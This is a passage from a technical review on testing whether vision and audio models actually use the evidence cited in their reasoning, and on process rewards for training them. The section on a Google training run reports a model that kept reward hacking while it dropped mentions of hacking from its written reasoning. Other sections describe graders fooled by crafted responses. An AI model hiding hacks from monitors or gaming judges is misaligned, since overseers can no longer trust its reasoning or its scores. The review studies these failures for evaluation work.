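Ding and colleagues also put each model's own boxes into the prompt before the question. This raised USE on the edited images to 61% for Qwen and 62% for InternVL. With larger images, Qwen's accuracy rose from 8% to 30%, but InternVL's fell from 10.5% to 7.2% because most of its boxes were wrong. On BEAF images where Qwen had boxed an object that was no longer there, its accuracy fell from 47% to zero. A high USE rate only means that the answers follow the model's perception, even when that perception is wrong.

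### Applying the test to the well

For a recording, a separate question about timing can replace the boxes. The table gives invented results for the original recording and the version with a six-second delay.

| Delays the model reports | Answers in metres | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s, then 6 s | 200–300, then 100–200 | The answer followed the evidence |
| 8 s, then 6 s | 200–300 both times | The model heard the change but didn't use it |
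| 8 s both times | 200–300 both times | The model missed the change, so the pair says nothing about use |
| 8 s, then 6 s | 200–300, then 300–400 | The answer changed in the wrong direction |

The USE formula counts the last row as a success because it checks only that the answers differ. For questions with more than two possible answers, it is better to also check whether the answer changed in the expected direction. A model that samples its answers at random may also give a different answer by chance, so the tester should ask about the unedited recording twice and see how often the answer changes without an edit.

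Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that the model draws its boxes, or reports the delay, in response to a separate question that directs its attention to the evidence. It may perceive less when asked only for the answer. A "seen, not used" result could then mean that the model can see the fifth leg when told to look for legs, which is a milder failure than seeing the leg and ignoring it.

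The study is also narrow. It tests small open models, and only three of its six datasets contain image pairs. For the two mathematics datasets, USE is the share of problems a model gets right from the image among those it gets right from its own written description. This measure requires an answer key and does not involve changing the evidence. A model that had memorised every problem would score 100% without using the diagrams, so the mathematics results are not comparable with the others.

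### Audio judges that hear a tone and ignore it

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether audio models use the way people speak, including tone, pitch and timing. As judges of voice assistants, the models are given a recording of a user and choose the better of two replies. Each pair of recordings has the same words spoken with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness, and each reply suits one of them, so a model that uses only the words can do no better than chance.

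The audit scores the judge on three tasks for every recording. P is 1 if the judge picks the right emotion when asked directly. O is 1 if it picks the right reply when given a transcript with the emotion written out. J is 1 if it picks the right reply from the audio, which is its intended job. The last column below gives results for Gemini-3-Pro on single utterances.

| P | O | J | Name of the state | Share of recordings |
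|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Reliable integrated judgment | about 54% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Potemkin failure | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Perception bottleneck | about 16% for all three bottleneck and full-stack states |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Response-mapping bottleneck | (included above) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Full-stack failure | (included above) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Shortcut: perception | about 11% for all three shortcut and accidental states |
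| 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortcut: response-mapping | (included above) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Accidental success | (included above) |

Only the 19% figure is published. The others are estimates from the model's accuracy of 65.3% and its 26% failure rate when P and O were both 1, assuming that they all come from the same prompt. Potemkin failures, in which the judge has both component skills but still picks the wrong reply, occurred on 26% of recordings for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 25% for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached the reliable state on only 37% and 38% of recordings and more often failed to recognise the emotion.

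Some of the Potemkin failures probably come from lucky guesses on P. Each question has two options, and Gemini-3-Pro recognised the emotion 76.5% of the time. If it either knew the emotion or guessed, it knew about 53% and guessed another 23.5% correctly. If it also guessed the reply in those lucky cases, it would get about half of them wrong, which could account for about 11 of the 19 points.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the judges left information unused. Miller and colleagues gave each judge a transcript labelled with the emotion that judge had detected, including any mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.4%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from 65.3% to 74.3%. The labels only repeated the judges' earlier answers, so they added no new information about the tone. This remedy is similar to putting a model's boxes into the prompt.

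Comparing recordings also made the task easier. Given both versions, Gemini-3-Pro matched them correctly with the two replies 91.0% of the time. A good result in a side-by-side test therefore doesn't show that a judge will use tone when it gets one recording at a time.

Longer conversations were harder still. The user becomes upset at different points in them, and the right reply addresses whatever caused the change. No judge did much better than chance when judging one conversation at a time, and Gemini-3-Pro had the highest share of reliable judgments, at 31%. Five people got between 88% and 92% right on a sample of these conversations. On the single utterances, five people scored between 62% and 100%, so some of those emotions may be hard for anyone to hear. Most of the speech is synthetic, although real recordings of the single utterances gave similar results. Google and OpenAI have since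 released stronger models than those in the audit, and these percentages may not apply to the newer models.

### Evidence that a chain states and then drops

A model's response sometimes shows that it hasn't followed its own evidence. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars of different colours. A good response lists the colours or asks which car the user means. The models nearly always answered with one colour, often just after listing the others. The table shows how often they gave a single answer on ambiguous images under four kinds of prompt.

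| Model | Question only | List the candidates first | Candidates marked on the image | Marked, with instructions to inspect, judge and decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

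Dai and colleagues call this process failure, as opposed to perceptual failure, and write that models which list the candidates correctly still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time. But rates that high occur only when the prompt doesn't ask for a list. The second column, which ranges from 10% to 85%, is better evidence. Gemini mostly stopped over-answering once it had made a list, so its problem seems to have been not looking carefully before it answered.

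Marking the cars hardly changed the other four models' behaviour, but the structured instructions changed it a lot. That fits the idea that poor perception was not their main problem. The models may also have seen the ambiguity all along and assumed that the user meant the most prominent car, as a person might. The structured instructions may have helped partly by telling them that they could list the options or ask. All five models still answered at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly, so the instructions did not simply make them ask every time.

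*MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a model correctly writes down the values from an image, in order, but then starts its argument from a different, misleading detail. The comparison that follows is valid given that starting point. When Tong and colleagues replaced images with captions, or with the code that draws them, accuracy rose by 10.2 to 23.6 percentage points across models and datasets.

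They attributed the gain to better selection of evidence and looked for support in the models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. In 600 examples, Qwen3.5-4B gave more weight to misleading evidence when answering from an image and more to correct evidence when answering from text. The pattern held in every layer they measured. But attention weights only show an association, not what would happen if the evidence were missing. Code can also state exact values that are hard to read off a chart, so part of the gain may come from easier perception.

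A judge assigning usage labels can catch both failures without an experiment if it compares the conclusion with all the earlier steps in the chain. A judge prompted to check claims one at a time may miss them, because each colour in the list is correct and "the car is red" follows from one of them.

### The effect of a single step

Changing the input tests whether an answer depends on the evidence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ask instead whether a particular step of the chain made a difference. They cut the chain off just before the step, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches the same final answer as the original chain. Then they do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

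advantage = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

In one geometry solution, two steps that look equally important both begin by raising the possibility of a mistake. The first didn't change the probability of the final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of an advantage can be as high as 0.1. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps across a run of steps rather than relying on single differences. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the answer's chances by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps qualified in mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with extended thinking off.

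The team then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did better, but mainly on chains with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in chains with wrong answers, close to the limit set by noise. In chains with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, although noise would have allowed about 72%. All the judges were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. A stronger judge might do better, but until someone shows that, a judge's choice of the step that decided the answer deserves little trust.

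A step can have zero advantage even when the answer depends on the evidence it cites. Suppose a model always hears the eight-second delay correctly. If we cut the chain before it mentions the delay, the model will hear eight seconds again and reach the same answer, so the step has zero advantage. But moving the splash would change the answer. Advantage measures what the written step adds to what the model would have done anyway, so it can't replace a counterfactual pair.

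This kind of test can reveal when an answer was settled before the reasoning began. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Adding a hint to the prompt raised agreement with the hinted answer from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of chains with any step that measurably affected the answer from 58% to 15%. The reasoning in the other 85% could still have been sensible.

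### Judging an explanation as an explanation

One reply is that a text-based usage label was never meant to describe what happened inside the model. The label shows whether the stated evidence is real and supports the conclusion, which is what someone wants to know when deciding whether to accept a model's conclusion about a recording. Similarly, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author came up with it. Olev and Alumäe's system chooses its answer before writing its justification, but the justification can still be worth reading.

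The reply is right for that purpose. A sound explanation gives the reader a reason to believe this answer, and a bad one deserves a low grade even if the answer rested on good grounds that the explanation left out. But assigning the label requires a judge that checks the argument and isn't swayed by fluent writing.

A grade for the chain of thought doesn't establish the model's ability. Li and colleagues treat the chain as a reliable proxy for reasoning ability because better chains tend to accompany right answers, but that correlation would also appear if capable models were better at both answering and explaining. Suppose a model cites a splash in a recording as evidence for its answer. To find out whether the model would still answer correctly if the splash came after six seconds, a developer has to change the recording. Report writers can avoid confusion by writing "the chain supports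 its answer with the splash" unless an experiment has shown that the model used the splash.

### When each test is worth its cost

Suppose a developer has 200 audio questions with ten-step chains. Text-based usage labels for the whole set take about 200 judge calls. These labels are enough to grade explanations and to find chains that contradict their own evidence.

Replacing the recording with a correct description takes another 200 calls to the tested model, plus the work of writing the descriptions if the reference captions aren't detailed enough. This is worth doing when wrong answers are common and it is unclear whether perception or reasoning caused them. The test reveals little about right answers, since a model that guesses or remembers the answer will pass.

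Counterfactual pairs require 200 edited recordings and about 600 more model calls. Each pair needs one call for the new answer and one per version to find out what the model perceives. Moving a splash takes minutes, but changing a speaker's emotion requires an actor or synthetic speech, and someone has to check that listeners can hear the difference. The test is worth this effort before anyone claims that a model relies on a certain kind of evidence, or uses an audio model to judge that evidence. A sample of pairs is often enough. If answers follow the evidence in 45 of 50 pairs where the model noticed the change, the 95% interval for the true rate is 79% to 96%.

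The choice of pairs matters more than their number. Qwen's rate was 92% on removed objects but 11% on images that contradicted a familiar count, so a test with only removed objects would have missed the problem. An audio test should therefore include surprising evidence, such as a clock that strikes thirteen, as well as ordinary changes.

Some systems may make the comparison easier. *Think2Listen* (2026) describes an audio agent that can query a recording about a specific cue before it commits to an answer. The agent's training uses the changes in its judgments of the candidate answers. A log of those changes would help show which evidence moved the agent towards its answer, but confirming this would still require altering the recording.

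Resampling every step takes by far the most compute of these tests. Sampling 50 continuations from each point in 200 ten-step chains means generating more than 100,000 continuations, and long chains can have hundreds of steps. It makes sense for a few chains where the exact turning point matters, such as when a developer needs to trace an unexpected failure.

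## Using the grades to diagnose and train models

Developers use process labels to find out what a model does badly, and sometimes as a reward to train it. Training needs more safeguards than diagnosis, which only has to be right about reasoning chains that already exist. A reward changes the chains the model writes next, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Perception accuracy in longer chains

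Mao and colleagues built CAFE to explain why training audio models to reason in writing before answering often helped less than training them to answer directly. In one comparison starting from Qwen2.5-Omni, training for direct answers raised accuracy on MMAR from 55.2% to 57.2%, while training with written reasoning lowered it to 54.6%.

Their explanation is "audio perception decay", in which a model's perception of the sounds gets worse as its text grows, so it starts to omit or invent sounds and then reasons from those mistakes. The correlations of 0.65 to 0.91 mentioned earlier, between perception accuracy (the share of mentioned sounds that were matched) and answer accuracy, reflect a shared decline in the four open models, where both measures fell as the chains got longer and eventually reached zero. The two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-Audio, showed no decline.

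Hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers, so the team also compared chains within groups of similarly difficult questions. They left out the hardest group because its chains varied too little in length. The table gives perception accuracy in percent.

| Model | Easy, short chains | Easy, long chains | Medium, short chains | Medium, long chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 60.7 | 48.3 |
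| MiMo-Audio | 58.1 | 38.2 | 55.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.6 | 31.7 | 37.3 | 22.0 |
| Audio-Reasoner | 34.4 | 26.7 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 32.6 | 20.8 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.0 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 6.1 |

Every model's scores fall by 8 to 20 points as chains get longer, on both easy and medium questions, so the difference in difficulty between the two groups doesn't account for the decline. But the groups may be a poor measure of how hard a recording is to hear. Short chains score within five points of each other on easy and medium questions, which would be odd if the medium recordings were much harder. Within each group, the long chains could still come from the least clear recordings. Sampling several chains for the same question and comparing the long ones with the short ones would show whether recording clarity explains the decline.

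Two of the four open models had no training in written reasoning, and the prompt told them to give the answer first and explain it afterwards, so errors in their explanations can't have caused the wrong answers. When Mao and colleagues reversed the order, the decline remained and accuracy hardly changed. Removing the instructions about reasoning changed accuracy by only about 0.8 points. So for these two models, the wrong answers and the poor long explanations probably had a common cause, such as a recording the model couldn't make out.

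### How the metric contributes to the decline

Only required sounds can count as matched, so correctly describing background sounds lowers perception accuracy. If the judge counts each sound once, the score can't exceed the number of required sounds divided by the number mentioned. For a chain that correctly describes all eight sounds in the living-room recording, the maximum is 50%. A longer chain usually mentions more sounds, which lowers its maximum score even if it identifies them all correctly.

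Neutral mentions probably aren't the whole explanation. They made up 6% to 14% of the sounds mentioned by each of the 13 models in the main results. MiMo-Audio's score fell by 20 points on easy questions, but only 7% of its mentions were neutral. For these alone to explain the drop, nearly all of them would have had to be in its long chains. But long chains also have more room for sounds that the judge counts as misused only because the question doesn't require them.

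Part of the correlation with answer accuracy may also come from the judge, which knows the correct answer when it assigns the labels.

Plotting the share of hallucinated sounds against chain length, using the existing labels, would show whether the models report sounds less accurately in long chains. If the share rises steeply, they do. If it stays flat while misused and neutral mentions rise, "perception decay" is the wrong name for the problem.

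Mao and colleagues don't claim that long reasoning is harmful in itself, and their own trained model is good evidence that it isn't. Its responses average about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and its perception accuracy is twice that of the model they started from. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and neither commercial model showed the decline, so a developer should repeat the measurement on a current model before trying to fix this problem.

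### MPAR²'s rewards

Mao and colleagues' remedy is MPAR² (Multi-step Perception-Aware Reasoning and Review). The model first describes the relevant sounds in order, then breaks the question into smaller ones and answers them, and finally reviews its work. The model learns this format by imitating 4,600 reasoning chains written by Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, and then undergoes reinforcement learning on about 41,500 further questions.

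For each question, the model writes several chains. The training method, GRPO, takes each chain's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Chains with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result less likely. The reward is:

reward = 1.5P + S + 1.5A(1 + 0.5R) + 0.1F

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and F is 1 if the chain follows the format. Qwen3-32B assigns the other scores, from 0 to 1, using the correct answer and a caption by Gemini-2.5-Pro. P is the score for the description of the sounds, and R is the score for the review. S is a weighted average of the geometric mean of the scores for individual steps (70%) and a score for the whole line of reasoning (30%).

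Here is how the reward might work on the four well chains, with invented scores and F = 1 throughout:

| Chain | P | S | A | R | Reward | GRPO result | GRPO result, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s, correct physics, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.85 | +1.57 | +1 |
| 7.5 s, correct physics, right answer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 2.70 | +0.04 | +1 |
| 8 s, all falling time, wrong answer | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | −0.46 | −1 |
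| 6 s, correct physics, wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | −1.14 | −1 |

Training on answers alone reinforces the misheard 7.5 seconds as strongly as the correct eight. These rewards barely reinforce the chain that reached the right answer by luck, and they penalize the chain that heard correctly less than the one that misheard.

The drawback is a heavy reliance on the judge, which assigns 3.25 of the 4.85 available points. A wrong answer with perfect scores for perception and steps would earn 2.6 points, more than the 1.6 for a right answer with worthless reasoning.

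The ablations, which remove rewards one or more at a time, give the following answer accuracies in percent:

| Version | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni before training | 65.9 | 55.2 |
| MPAR² format, rewards for answer and format only | 72.8 | 57.5 |
| With review reward | 73.1 | 58.2 |
| With review and step rewards | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| With review and perception rewards | 74.1 | 59.6 |
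| With all three | 74.6 | 60.3 |

The three process rewards accounted for about a fifth of the improvement on MMAU and a little over half on MMAR, which requires more reasoning. The perception reward made the largest difference of the three, but the effects were small. Removing the step reward, for example, lowered the MMAR score by 0.7 points, or seven questions in 1,000.

### What MPAR² improved

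The earlier breakdown of CAFE's scores showed that MPAR²'s perception accuracy doubled, but about two thirds of that gain was actually a gain in usage. The ablations measured only answers, so they don't show which reward was responsible for the gain.

Process rewards may not have been necessary for most of MPAR²'s improvement. Omni-R1, another model trained from Qwen2.5-Omni, was trained to answer directly, without written reasoning. It misused 12.9% of the sounds it mentioned, compared with 28.7% for the original model and 7.7% for MPAR². It hallucinated 28.8% of them, compared with 29.6% for the original and 23.1% for MPAR². Training on answers therefore achieved three quarters of the reduction in misuse but hardly any of the reduction in hallucinations. The choice of training questions must matter too, because when Mao and colleagues trained for direct answers on their own data, perception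 accuracy rose by less than one point.

A smaller MPAR² model, with 3 billion parameters, shows how loosely the score is tied to right answers. Its perception accuracy rose from 28.5% to 61.0%, but its accuracy on MMAR rose only from 53.8% to 55.6%. (The published rates for this model contain an error. Matched, hallucinated and misused sounds add up to 103% of those mentioned.)

The training reward also resembles the test. The judge checks for sounds that are essential to the question, and CAFE then gives credit to responses that mention those sounds and little else. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to leave out other sounds.

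### Rubrics from a model's own right answers

MPAR² needs a trustworthy caption for every training recording. For questions about images, *AutoRubric-R1V* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a reference from the answering model's own successes, so it doesn't need one from people or a stronger model.

In one example, the question is how many rhombuses make up a folding door, and the correct answer is 20. One reasoning chain reaches 20, halves it to 10, adds one to get 11, and then gives 20 as the final answer anyway. A reward based only on the final answer gives this chain full marks.

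To build a rubric, the model attempts each question eight times. If more than three attempts are right, a text-only language model compares the correct ones and turns the steps they share into a rubric of three or four items on average. It leaves out steps that appear in only a few attempts because they are probably mistakes or detours. During training, a judge checks each new attempt against the rubric, and the reward is a weighted average of the answer grade and the share of rubric items met.

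Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way. They report results on six benchmarks that were state of the art at the time, and more faithful reasoning in a separate evaluation.

The method is weak at grading perception, because responses with correct final answers can share a misreading. Suppose a model usually hears the splash in the well after 7.5 seconds. Most of its correct responses will contain that figure, so the checklist may require it, and a chain that correctly reports eight seconds would lose a point. The method also produced no rubric for a third of the 38,870 training questions, mostly ones the model gets wrong, where it has the most to learn.

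### Letting a program check what it can

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's role instead. Its method, RLR³, sorts each rubric's criteria by whether a program can check them. When a criterion checks a number, a time or a position in an image, a language model copies the value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. A judge grades the remaining criteria, giving each no credit, half credit or full credit.

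In the well problem, a program would compare the stated delay with eight seconds, and the judge would decide whether the chain of reasoning included the returning sound.

The model that copies the value doesn't see the target, because it might copy that instead. Neither that model nor the judge sees the image, because a judge that does may work out the answer and give credit for something the response never stated. The rubric also marks some criteria as essential. Failing any of them reduces the whole reward to zero, so extra detail can't make up for the failure, as it can when every criterion counts equally.

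The base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, averaged 73.5 on 15 image benchmarks. The team trained it on three sets of questions, with these results:

| Training questions | Answer rewards only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Most of the improvement again came from rewarding answers, and the rubrics added 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both methods, the team saved ten versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained models' scores are slightly higher than they would be on new questions.

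The audit of the grader is more informative. Yu and colleagues tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones, split into four equal groups. Some of the bad responses were written to fool it. The last four columns show how often it gave undeserved credit.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
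| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can also see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Can also see the targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four graders perform about equally well on ordinary responses, with the one without the program slightly ahead. They differ clearly only on bad responses. Small differences matter more in training than in evaluation, because training reinforces behavior that earns undeserved credit. Even the best version gives undeserved credit to 18% of responses designed to fool it.

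### Checking what a step relies on

*Grounding the Score* presents EVPV-PRM, which trains a verifier and leaves the answering model unchanged. The verifier is a process reward model for image questions. It addresses an ambiguity in such models, where a low score for a step may mean either that the reasoning is bad or that the image was misread.

For each step, the answering model must state the visual fact it relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or state that there is none. A separate model reads the image once and lists measurements, relations and parts. Software compares the stated facts with this list and calculates how reliable the solution's visual claims are. Step scores range from −1 to 1, and if reliability is low, the scores of all steps that rely on the image move towards zero.

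The verifier scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM, the earlier reward model from Wang and colleagues. Without the list of extracted facts, it scored 62.1. Shrinking a step's score towards zero can't change its sign, so it can't turn a "wrong" step into a "correct" one when the cut-off is zero. The better step labels therefore seem to come from giving the verifier the facts rather than from shrinking the scores.

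When the verifier picked the best of eight solutions by InternVL2.5-38B, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 55.2%, compared with 50.7% for VisualPRM. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the two verifiers were nearly level, at 41.7% and 41.4%.

The adjustment can backfire by weakening the penalty for a misread step. For example, low reliability could shrink the verifier's score for that step from −0.9 to −0.1. The method also assumes that the answering model declares its visual claims honestly, which is reasonable when nothing rewards hiding them. But if a developer used these scores as a training reward, a model could avoid a lower score by declaring that a step doesn't rely on the image.

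### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

A Google model learned to leave things out during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

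If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the model by searching for hacking words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

The run was small and not part of any production model's training. In a comparable run with no visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty is why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

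Rewarding accurate perception differs from Google's penalty, which a model could avoid most easily by no longer admitting to hacks. A perception reward is given for true statements about the recording, so a model can't get it by staying silent. A judge can also check those statements against the recording, whereas a chain that omits a hack contains nothing to check.

But a penalty for hallucinated or misused sounds works more like Google's, because a model can avoid it by saying less. If the living-room chain is cut to "A woman is talking, a man laughs and a child sings. The answer is four," all three sounds are matched, so perception accuracy rises from 37.5% to 100%, and the hallucination and misuse rates fall to zero. Yet the model may still be counting the newsreader on the television as the fourth person, and only the omission rate, still 25%, indicates a problem.

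A reward for perception therefore has to count omissions. MPAR²'s reward does, because its perception score includes completeness. The model's omission rate fell from 57% to 31%, so it didn't simply learn to report less. The fall in misuse is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned not to mention a sound may still rely on it.

A developer can also reward a separate description of the recording and leave the chain of thought unrewarded. This removes the direct pressure on the model to hide things in its chain of thought, although the model may then write a good description and not use it when answering.

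### Testing a model after training

A judge used to train a model is a poor choice for evaluating it, because the model has had thousands of chances to learn which outputs that judge scores highly. Suppose perception errors fall from 30% of claims to 10% according to the training judge, while human labels for the same chains show a fall from 30% to 24%. The model has improved by 6 percentage points, and the other 14 points of apparent improvement come from wrong claims that the judge fails to flag.

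Mao and colleagues took some precautions against this. They used Qwen3-32B for the rewards and Gemini-3-Pro for the CAFE labels, and they drew the training and test questions from different datasets. But Gemini models wrote the captions for both training and testing, so a sound they tend to misidentify could cause errors in both the reward and the test.

People should also label a fresh sample of the trained model's chains, including many claims that the judge passed. Training removes the errors that the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses, so the judge's sensitivity on chains from before training may not hold afterwards. The planted-error test is worth repeating too, with errors placed in the trained model's chains.

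It is harder for a model to pass a counterfactual pair just by rewording its reasoning chain. In the living-room recording, a developer could remove the newsreader's voice and ask again how many people there are. The right answer is still four, but a model that had been counting the newsreader as a person in the room will probably say three, even if its list of sounds has become tidier.

Held-out questions are no longer an independent test if developers keep using them to make choices about the model. A mild example is choosing among ten saved versions by their benchmark scores, as Yu and colleagues did, while adjusting the reward after every disappointing test result is more serious. The simplest protection is to use one set of questions for these choices and keep another, with its own human labels, for a single measurement at the end.
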